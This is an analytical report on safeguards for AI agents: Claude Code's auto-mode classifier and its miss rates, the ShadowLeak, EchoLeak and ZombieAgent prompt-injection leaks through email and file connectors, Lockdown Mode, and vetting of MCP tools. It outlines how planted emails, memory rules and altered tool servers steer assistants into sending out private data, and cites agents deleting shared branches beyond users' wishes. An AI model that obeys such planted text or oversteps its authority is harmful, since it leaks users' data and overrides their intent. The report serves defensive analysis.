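More prompts can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has already approved three hundred harmless ones. The second reviewer has more chances to stop a malicious action, but is more likely to approve it.

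Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar problem in commercial products, where most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line.

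When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These figures alone don't show whether users review the prompts carefully, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, an attentive user would also approve 97% of them. Comparing them with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many of those rejections presumably concern software design rather than safety, but they show that users read plans and are willing to reject them.

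### How auto mode decides

Auto mode puts a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when Claude proposes an action:

1. Claude Code first applies fixed rules. Tools that only read or search go ahead, as do commands the user has already allowed. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as blanket permission for Python.
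2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In a quick first pass, it answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, the classifier looks again and reasons through it. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorised it.
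5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of the code). Claude listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode's classifier would block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

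The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't use them to influence the classifier toward a bad decision. It removed the results because an attacker would plant instructions there. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked the name up or invented it. A separate program scans the tool results for prompt injection and, if it finds something suspicious, adds a warning before Claude reads them.

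The second step does not cover project files that control live systems. Version control preserves the earlier text of these files, but an edit to one could do damage before anyone reviews it.

### Errors in both directions

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and published the results for the quick first pass as well as the full process.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First pass alone | Full process |
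|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look makes the product usable but less safe. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the first pass alone would wrongly block about 17, while the full process would block about one. But the second look also roughly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic could have chosen a stricter setting but evidently judged that users wouldn't tolerate it. That judgment is reasonable, given how many of them had already turned off the prompts.

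The 17% miss rate is the most important figure in the table and the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

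In an outside test of the same weakness, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage wasn't (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). Automated permission systems missed some of the cases where the agent exceeded its authority, according to the summary in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Because the requests were ambiguous by design, the test shows where auto mode is weak but not how often it fails in ordinary work.

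### The case for making it the default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it recommended the feature mainly to people who would otherwise have turned off the prompts altogether. It said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each prompt carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The default also applied to those careful users unless they had chosen another setting.

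Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that few users are careful in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. So the realistic alternative to auto mode was often no review at all.

The main new evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers became less attentive as the session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

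Even testers who had just started approved five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much because they had nothing to lose in a test environment. An engineer working on her own company's database would probably do better, but to match auto mode on these commands she would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

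Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Having reviewers like these check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so people using it may have been working more often on systems where a mistake is serious. A model graded the sessions, and the sample excludes unflagged sessions.

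Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Little of that result is due to auto mode, since the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

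None of this updates the 17% miss rate on real overreach, the kind of failure closest to what happened to Grigorev and reportedly to Amazon.

The August change did not apply to Enterprise customers or to anyone who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review it, and planned to extend the default to these users within about a month. It still advised people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although the published data covered only Claude Code.

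### Do a classifier's repeated mistakes cancel the gain?

On average, the classifier stops far more dangerous commands than the testers did. If Claude attempted 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the experiment, the testers would let through about 864 and auto mode about 110. Auto mode also lets Claude work for longer without interruption, so Claude may attempt more dangerous commands in total. Claude would have to attempt nearly eight times as many to do as much harm, or about five times as many if the classifier's miss rate is 17% rather than 11%.

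The average doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. If 1,000 inattentive people each see the same bad command, about 136 refuse it, and a few may report it. If the classifier misjudges that command, it may let it through nearly every time, without showing anyone a prompt they might report. A new version of Claude that repeatedly takes a harmful action the classifier doesn't recognise could therefore damage many projects before Anthropic finds out.

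However, Anthropic can correct a classifier for everyone at once, as it did after Apollo's attacks, and it has no comparable way to make tired users read more carefully. The shared mistakes are a good reason to monitor auto mode closely and retest it with each new model, but they don't seem to justify going back to prompts that people approve without reading.

The case for auto mode is weakest where one mistake would do great damage. Anthropic advises users to review such work by hand, but they can do so only if they recognise it. Lemkin didn't know that his test database was also his live one, and Grigorev's laptop held wrong information about which site was real. Replit's separation of the two databases protects people in that position even if they, the agent and a classifier all miss the danger. A developer who wants an agent to act without asking should first limit what its credentials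 can delete, and keep backups that the agent can't reach.

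## Email and file connectors: private data added to a released product

A review of an email or file connector needs to look for leaks as well as accidents, because a leak of private data, unlike the deletion of a database, can't be reversed with a backup. In June 2025 OpenAI added email and file connectors to deep research, a ChatGPT feature released four months earlier for research on the public web. Two weeks later, a security company reported that a single email could make the feature disclose data from a user's mailbox. OpenAI had assessed deep research before its launch, but it doesn't appear to have published a new assessment after adding connectors.

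### What OpenAI assessed in February 2025

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) appeared on 25 February, about three weeks after the first subscribers got deep research. The feature could search the web, read files the user uploaded and run Python code in a closed environment with no internet access.

OpenAI expected prompt injection to cause two kinds of harm. A malicious web page might make deep research give a wrong answer, for example by recommending the wrong product. It might also make deep research reveal something private. In OpenAI's example, a user includes an API key (a password for software) in a question about some code, and an attacker extracts the key. OpenAI didn't let deep research visit or construct arbitrary web addresses, because an address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site.

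The published test measured only the first kind of harm. It used five attacks, each meant to alter the final answer, for instance by making it read "hacked" or advertise a website. About 2 of 1,166 attempts succeeded against the version OpenAI released. That is a good result, though OpenAI warned that some real attacks would be more advanced. None of the five attacks tried to steal data, so the test doesn't show whether the restriction on web addresses worked.

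Another problem was that a user could ask deep research to collect scattered facts about someone else, such as their address, family and past activities, and assemble them into a profile. OpenAI's privacy tests used 255 prompts to check whether the model followed the company's rules on personal data.

### What the connectors changed

OpenAI began in May 2025 with a connector to GitHub, where developers store code, and said it planned more, according to The Decoder. It announced more on 4 June. devicebase's *Connectors in beta for deep research (Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu)* (2025), a copy of the release note, names eleven services, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint. Business and education customers could use them worldwide, but Plus and Pro subscribers in Switzerland, the UK and the European Economic Area had to wait. OpenAI promoted deep research's ability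 to read internal sources "alongside the web", according to Thurrott.

| | Deep research in February 2025 | Deep research with connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Private data it could reach | What the user typed or uploaded | Her mailbox, calendar, stored files and code |
| Who could plant instructions | Anyone whose web page it read | Also anyone who could email her or share a file with her |
| Whose privacy was at stake | Mainly people with details online | Also the user, her correspondents and her employer's customers |
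| Published injection test | Five attacks on the final answer | None specific to this combination |

OpenAI assured customers that the connectors would respect existing permissions, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Business Features Now Include Gmail/Outlook Connectors* reports. This helps protect files from curious colleagues, since an employee who can't open the salary file can't have ChatGPT read it for her. It does little against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant acts with the user's permissions, which include access to all her own mail.

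The closest thing to a published reassessment is the system card for ChatGPT agent, dated 17 July 2025, which covered connectors and tested attempts to steal data the agent would have to fetch. But those results were published six weeks after the connectors launched and concerned a newly trained model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the original deep research feature also stayed available in a separate menu. OpenAI has added dated updates to that launch post, including one from 10 February 2026 announcing that deep research can connect to any app. None of the updates mentions a new safety assessment or the June 2025 connectors.

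OpenAI may well have tested the connectors privately. Its Preparedness Framework probably didn't require a new assessment for them, as with a permission to send email. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, published later, in November 2025, lists access to data in other apps among the abilities that create new security challenges.

OpenAI's release notes for more recent connections are no more informative. On 27 October 2026 it let users on every plan connect their iCloud mail and calendar, but its release note did not mention any tests. In the next day's note, about texting a dot (one of OpenAI's always-on agents), it mentioned extensive penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break in. OpenAI could report such work for a mail connector too.

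### ShadowLeak and EchoLeak

The security company Radware reported the deep research flaw, which it called ShadowLeak, through OpenAI's bug bounty programme on 18 June 2025. An attacker only had to send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked deep research to go through their inbox, it could follow those instructions and send private information to the attacker. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

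According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Insurance Journal (2025) dates the fix itself to 3 September. Users were therefore exposed for between seven and eleven weeks after OpenAI learned of the problem.

The data left through a web request to an address the attacker controlled, which OpenAI's restriction on web addresses was supposed to prevent. Either OpenAI had loosened the restriction by June or Radware found a way around it, and OpenAI's comment to The Record doesn't make clear which.

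EchoLeak was a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's documents, messages and other Microsoft 365 data. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had already fixed it when it published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June.

| | ShadowLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposed | Gmail contents; probably files and records in other connected services | Chat histories, documents and SharePoint content |
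| Reported to the company | 18 June 2025 | January 2025 |
| Fixed | Between early August and 3 September 2025 | May 2025 |
| Made public | 18 September 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| Known victims | None | None |
| Action customers had to take | None reported | None |

Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak only with Gmail. It said the same technique would work with other connectors and could expose contracts, meeting notes or customer records. That seems likely, because deep research would read a planted instruction in a shared document much as it reads one in an email.

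There is no evidence that either flaw caused anyone a loss, but that is more reassuring for EchoLeak than for ShadowLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Microsoft runs the servers where traces would be. For ShadowLeak, the statement came from Radware, which can't see OpenAI's records. Radware also said that a business using ChatGPT would find such a theft nearly impossible to detect, because the data went straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker without crossing the business's network.

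Both companies made their repairs on their own servers, which let them protect every customer at once. Field Effect, a security company, dates Microsoft's repair to May. Radware later found another flaw, which it named ZombieAgent, in OpenAI's defences against prompt injection, and OpenAI patched it on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The connectors had come out of beta that month.

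ZombieAgent was worse in one respect because, according to Radware (2026), an attacker could plant rules in the assistant's long-term memory so that it would keep collecting data in later conversations. OpenAI had reduced this risk in ChatGPT agent by turning memory off at launch. Radware's press release also claims that attackers are already exploiting such blind spots. This is poor evidence of real attacks, because the release's legal notice classes the claim as a "forward-looking" statement and Radware sells protection against these attacks.

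### Why neither flaw needed a more capable model

In February, deep research could already read text from strangers and make requests over the web. The Gmail connector added a large store of private data, completing the combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta, so ShadowLeak could work without deep research getting any better at reasoning, coding or biology. The connector also gave attackers a better way in, because they could email a particular person and wait for her to ask about her inbox instead of hoping that deep research would open their web page.

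A test of the model's dangerous capabilities would probably have given the same results before and after this change, so a reviewer who checked only whether the model had crossed a threshold could correctly have reported no difference. A reviewer who labelled each tool with the properties it adds would have found the problem in a few minutes.

Copilot had the same ingredients. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs' researchers argued that an email from outside should never be able to influence what happens to privileged data. Copilot's permission system controlled which documents Copilot could read for a user, but a stranger's email could still affect what Copilot did with them.

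OpenAI could have foreseen ShadowLeak from its own system card. In its February example, the secret was an API key within reach of a feature that reads strangers' text, and an inbox holds thousands of such secrets. A more capable model might resist the planted email more often, as several of Anthropic's newer models do in browser tests, but it might also be better at finding the most valuable messages if the attack succeeded.

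### What Lockdown Mode switches off

On 10 February 2026, OpenAI let deep research connect to any app. Three days later, it announced Lockdown Mode, which turns off or limits features that could leak data, and "Elevated Risk" labels, which warn users about certain features that stay on.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as a setting for a small number of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and as unnecessary for most users. At first only customers on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans could use it, and their administrators chose whom it applied to. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and small businesses. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, the mode has these effects:

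- ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages instead of live ones.
- It may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode don't work at all.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, connect to the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, but it can use files the user uploads.
- On personal accounts, it can't use live connections or make changes in other apps where this conflicts with the mode's protections.

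These limits hold even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. If ChatGPT reads only saved pages, even a fully hijacked model can't use browsing to send anything to an attacker's site. OpenAI says it disables a feature entirely when it can't give strong guarantees of this kind, and it evidently can't yet give them for deep research.

Large organisations have to make more of the decisions themselves. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app in their workspaces. Instead, OpenAI advises administrators on the risk of each app and action. It rates any use of an untrusted app as high risk, along with changes made through a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. Reading from a trusted app is medium risk, as is making a change that only trusted people can see. OpenAI doesn't list a low-risk category.

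Another medium-risk option was to have ChatGPT search an existing index of a source, which reduces live requests to the outside service. But OpenAI retired its administrator-managed sync connectors on 16 October 2026 and directed customers to real-time versions. Some organisations may therefore have lost a safer way to connect their files, though OpenAI also introduced controls over which content the real-time versions can reach.

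Grading apps one at a time can miss risks that arise from combining them with other tools. OpenAI rates reading Gmail as a medium-risk action, but ShadowLeak showed that it became a serious risk only when combined with live web access. Lockdown Mode removes that access, though OpenAI warns that data could still escape through enabled apps or unforeseen combinations. A planted instruction can also still corrupt an answer. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, perhaps one in which they want deep research to look at something sensitive.

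### What would remove an "Elevated Risk" label

The labels apply to a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser, mostly ones that involve the network. For example, a developer who lets Codex use the internet sees the label in the settings, with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. In ChatGPT's settings for connected apps, OpenAI also describes the broadest permission, "Allow all actions", as having elevated risk.

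OpenAI will remove a label once it determines that advances in security have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use. It hasn't said what attack success rate would be low enough or whether anyone outside the company would check, so an outsider who saw a label disappear couldn't tell what evidence had justified the decision. Basing the decision on security is still an improvement on OpenAI's reason for asking less often about health data, which was that most users had already chosen not to be asked.

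### Do the labels shift the burden to users?

A label doesn't make the feature any safer, and users must still decide whether to accept the risk. In *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) praised Lockdown Mode because it cuts off the outgoing channel with rules that an attacker can't override by persuading the model. He added that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against determined attempts to steal their data.

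OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied that some people face more risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, and that losing features is worthwhile for them. OpenAI also argued in its announcement that some users may be comfortable with the risk and should be able to choose.

The reply is correct but incomplete. An attacker who has to write a convincing email for each target will prefer a finance director to a student, and the student may find deep research very useful. Turning it off for everyone would take it away from people like the student to protect the few whom such an attacker would pursue. Administrators who know what data their company holds are also fairly well placed to decide for its staff.

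It is less convincing for ordinary users. The same crafted email can go to a million addresses at almost no extra cost, and most inboxes contain something worth stealing, such as a password reset link. The user also lacks the information she would need to choose well. Suppose that a leak of her mail would cost her $5,000, and that she would pay $50 a year to keep the features Lockdown Mode removes. She should turn it on if it would prevent a successful attack with a probability of more than 1% a year:

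50 / 5,000 = 0.01

She can estimate both sums better than OpenAI can, but OpenAI is much better placed to estimate the probability, and it hasn't published an estimate. Her calculation also leaves out the people who have written to her. Their emails would leak along with hers, and they have no setting they can change to prevent it.

A user's exposure can also grow without any change in her habits. ShadowLeak worked only after the user had asked deep research to look at her inbox. Since 29 September 2026, users of supported apps have been able to set ChatGPT to start a task whenever something happens in a connected account. Someone who accepted the risk in February might not accept it for a task that a stranger's message can trigger.

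I think users' differing exposure justifies offering Lockdown Mode but is a weak reason to leave the default as it is. OpenAI could limit each deep research task to either private mail or the live web unless the user deliberately chose both. This would spoil some of the reports OpenAI advertised when it launched the connectors, such as one that compares a company's sales figures with its competitors'. Users can already limit deep research to trusted sites, so OpenAI could begin by making that the default whenever a mailbox is connected.

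## Third-party tools: how directories and permission tiers vet them

OpenAI could fix ShadowLeak on its own servers because it ran the software the attack exploited. When a tool comes from an outside developer, the AI company usually doesn't have the code or control the machine it runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a directory of outside tools and check submissions before listing them. These checks can catch careless developers and misleading labels, but they are much weaker against a developer who behaves well during the review and changes the tool afterwards.

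### ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, for example to look up flights or order groceries. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the first ones came from twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, and OpenAI first offered them to a small group of developers and paying subscribers from a waitlist.

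OpenAI's red teamers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent email and spam, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI cited these findings as one reason for releasing plugins gradually. It also set technical limits on its own two plugins. The web browser could make only GET requests, and the code interpreter had no internet access. For other companies' plugins, OpenAI said only that it would restrict risky behaviour and show users more clearly when a plugin was operating.

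In a systematic evaluation of the plugin platform, Iqbal and colleagues called OpenAI's restrictions "modest" and its review process "frail", though they based their judgment of the review process partly on anecdotes they had found online. A guide from MIT Sloan warned users to be careful when signing up for the services behind the plugins, because OpenAI didn't verify those services directly.

Reviewing plugins one at a time also couldn't show how they would interact. Developers wrote one description of each plugin for people and another for the model. When a user switched on several plugins, ChatGPT put the documentation for all of them into the same conversation, and the model chose which to call. Text from one plugin could therefore influence how the model used another. For example, a malicious shopping plugin might return a product page telling the model to search the user's Slack messages.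 Iqbal and colleagues pointed out that plain-language descriptions can cause problems even without an attacker, because the model may interpret them too broadly or too narrowly.

MIT Sloan reports a limit of three plugins per conversation. But developers built thousands of plugins, according to Gizmodo, so OpenAI couldn't have tested every set of three.

OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its forum. The reasons seem to have been commercial. KnowTechie quotes OpenAI as citing the popularity of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users and developers could build. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier said that plugins lacked "product market fit". OpenAI now reuses the name "plugin" for a package that can contain written instructions for the model (skills),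 a connection to an outside service, or both.

### The Model Context Protocol

These newer plugins connect to outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer who follows it can offer the same tool to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many other products. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers. The Model Context Protocol project (2025) counted over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP.

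A tool call under MCP works roughly like this:

1. A developer runs a server, a program that offers one or more tools.
2. When an assistant connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with each one's name, description, accepted inputs and safety labels.
3. The model reads the list. If a tool seems useful for the user's request, the model writes a call that names the tool and supplies the inputs.
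4. The assistant's software passes the call to the server, sometimes after asking the user.
5. The server does the work and returns a result, which the model reads.

Text from an outsider reaches the model in the second and fifth steps. In the fifth, neither the user nor the AI company can see whether the server did anything besides what it reported.

MCP has four optional safety labels for tools, called hints. They indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside people and systems. If the developer leaves a label out, the assistant is supposed to assume the least safe answer.

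During the design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, wondered what use an assistant could make of a tool label it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that assistants should ignore every label from an untrusted server. The compromise was to treat labels as untrusted by default and let each assistant decide how much weight to give them. MCP's maintainers (2026) acknowledge that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to enforce it through network controls or a sandbox.

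The labels also describe one tool at a time, so they can't reveal a lethal trifecta spread across several servers. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. In March 2026 they were considering five proposals for new labels. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would label how trustworthy and how sensitive data is. An assistant could use such labels to treat a session as tainted once the model had read a stranger's text, then require approval for anything that might send data out.

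### What developers submit and what the companies test

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules about what a tool may do, but OpenAI asks for more evidence before listing it.

| | OpenAI's plugin directory | Anthropic's connector directory |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | People and businesses whose identity OpenAI has verified | Anyone on a paid Claude plan, subject to role requirements in organisations |
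| Tests the developer supplies | Five tasks the tool should do, three it shouldn't, and a video | Confirmation that they have run every tool |
| Test account | Required with the submission if the tool needs a login | A reviewer asks for it if the listing goes to closer review |
| Check before listing | Automated scans, then a decision by the review team | An automated scan, with human review for some |
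| Safety labels | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each with a justification | A title, and either read-only or destructive |

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires the developer to prove control of the server's web domain by posting a code there. The test account must contain sample data and work without a text-message code or other second login step, so reviewers can use it immediately. OpenAI's sample submission, for a plugin that searches notes, includes three requests the plugin should not fulfil: to transfer $100, delete all the notes, and open a workspace the user can't access.

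These tests help find tools that break or overstep in ordinary use. They are much less useful for catching a dishonest developer, who writes all eight tests, creates the test account, and could program the server to behave well only for that account. Another gap is instructions planted by a stranger, because none of OpenAI's three sample requests involves an attack. OpenAI's reviewers may run their own attacks, but OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* doesn't include a failed attack test in its four common reasons for rejection: a server the reviewers can't connect to, wrong results on the developer's tests, personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, and labels that don't match what the tool does.

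Anthropic lists most tools after only the automated scan. It labels them "Community", and before a user connects one, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. Anthropic may then select connectors for "Verified" review, in which its staff test each tool, but it states that verification "isn't a security audit". An earlier version of *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". The newer wording refers to quality and compatibility, which promises less but gives users a better idea of what the checkmark means.

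Both companies restrict what developers can write in a tool's description, which partly addresses the weakness of the 2023 plugins. Anthropic's (2026) directory policy bans hidden or encoded instructions, descriptions that interfere with other tools, and tools that direct Claude to fetch new instructions from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Plugins* bans text that manipulates how the model chooses between plugins, including tool names such as "best" or "official". A scanner can check descriptions for such text fairly easily, but malicious instructions also work in the results a server returns, and the scanner can't check all of those in advance.

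OpenAI and Anthropic ban some kinds of tools however well they work. Neither company accepts tools that transfer money or cryptocurrency. OpenAI also prohibits plugins from collecting health records, payment card data, government identity numbers or passwords. Anthropic excludes tools that mainly generate images, audio or video with AI. These bans are crude, but they spare reviewers from judging whether a particular developer's safeguards are good enough for the most dangerous uses.

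### How the labels become permission tiers

The labels help determine when an assistant asks its user for permission. According to Anthropic's review criteria, Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user to confirm each time, but it always asks before running a destructive one. OpenAI wants developers to apply the write-action label to anything that sends data out, so that ChatGPT can ask the user first.

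Developers often get the labels wrong. Anthropic has reported that missing labels account for 30% of its rejections. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a rejection notice that asked the developer to set every label explicitly to true or false and justify each setting by what the tool does. If the server labels a tool as able to make changes, calling it "functionally read-only" in the submission has no effect, and the developer has to correct the label on the server.

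The companies also define "destructive" differently. MCP distinguishes destructive changes from ones that only add something. OpenAI applies the label to anything irreversible, including sending a message, while Anthropic applies it to tools that modify or delete data. The table applies the two companies' rules to four tools an email assistant might have.

| Tool | Labels under OpenAI's rules | Label under Anthropic's rules | Must Claude ask each time? |
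|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Read-only, not open-world | Read-only | No |
| Save a new draft | Neither read-only nor destructive, not open-world | Probably destructive, since it modifies the mailbox | Probably |
| Send an email | Destructive, open-world | Destructive | Yes |
| Look something up on the public web | Read-only, open-world | Read-only | No |

The labels work well for sending email, which both companies place in the most cautious tier, but badly for searching a mailbox. OpenAI tells developers to label a tool as not open-world if it stays within a private account, even when another company hosts the account. A mailbox search therefore gets the safest combination of labels, although it gives the model both private data and strangers' text. MCP's maintainers are more cautious and recommend treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted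 content.

A mail search tool and a web tool, both read-only, could also leak mail when used together, much as in ShadowLeak, if the web tool can open any address the model writes. Claude might not ask for approval before using either one. OpenAI's instruction to treat sending data out as a write action should cover this case, but OpenAI also lists web search as an example of a read-only tool, so a developer could reasonably follow the example and miss the danger.

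Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write, and tells developers to split it, ideally with separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. OpenAI requires the destructive label if even one mode of a tool can do irreversible harm. That label is accurate, but an assistant that relied on it would ask for approval before harmless reading as often as before deletion. The Claude Code experiment suggested that users who click through many harmless prompts are more likely to approve a bad one, so splitting the tool seems better.

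Anthropic's use of the labels is harder to defend for Community connectors. MCP requires assistants to distrust labels from untrusted servers, but Anthropic lists Community connectors by default after an automated scan and says their tools run the same way as those of Verified connectors. A developer whom nobody at Anthropic has checked closely can therefore label a tool read-only so that it skips the confirmation. The scan may catch that label on a tool called "delete file", but it is unlikely to catch it on a tool called "find file" whose server also deletes things, because nothing in the name or description would reveal the deletion.

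Anthropic and OpenAI reserve some features for developers they have examined more closely. At Anthropic, only Verified connectors can show embedded websites inside Claude or use a different server address for each customer. OpenAI allows customer-specific addresses only for developers it has an established relationship with, and gives plugins that embed outside web pages extra manual review. Unlike labels alone, these tiers limit what an unfamiliar developer can do. But neither company's published criteria require a developer to pass this closer review before offering a tool that can both read private mail and send messages.

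### What forces a new review

After a tool is approved, its developer can change its definition (the name, description, inputs and labels that the model sees) or only the code on the server. OpenAI checks daily for changes to the definition. Neither company requires a new review when only the server code changes.

| Change after approval | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Unavailable until it passes automated checks | Developer adds it without resubmitting |
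| New description or label | Old definition stays until the new one passes | Developer changes it without resubmitting |
| New code behind the same definition | No new review | No new review |
| New display name for the listing | New package and review | New review |
| Server moves to a new domain | New plugin, with a full review | Not stated |

OpenAI's system is the stricter of the two. If a notes plugin adds a tool for creating notes, changes its search tool and drops its archive tool, OpenAI removes the archive tool immediately at the next scan. It makes the new tool available only if that tool passes a completed check, and it keeps the old search definition unless the update passes one too.

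But OpenAI stores only the definition, and acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them. For example, the developer of an email tool could get it approved, wait until many people use it, and then change the server to send a hidden copy of every message to a second address. The tool's name, description, inputs and labels would stay the same, so OpenAI's daily comparison would find no difference. The user would still see a confirmation with the right recipient and text, and approve it. Neither company's published process would reliably catch this unless somebody noticed the copies and reported them.

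Developers of connectors listed in Anthropic's directory can also add new tools without a new submission. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. The current version omits that statement. The directory policy promises initial and ongoing reviews, but Anthropic doesn't specify how often the ongoing reviews happen or what prompts them.

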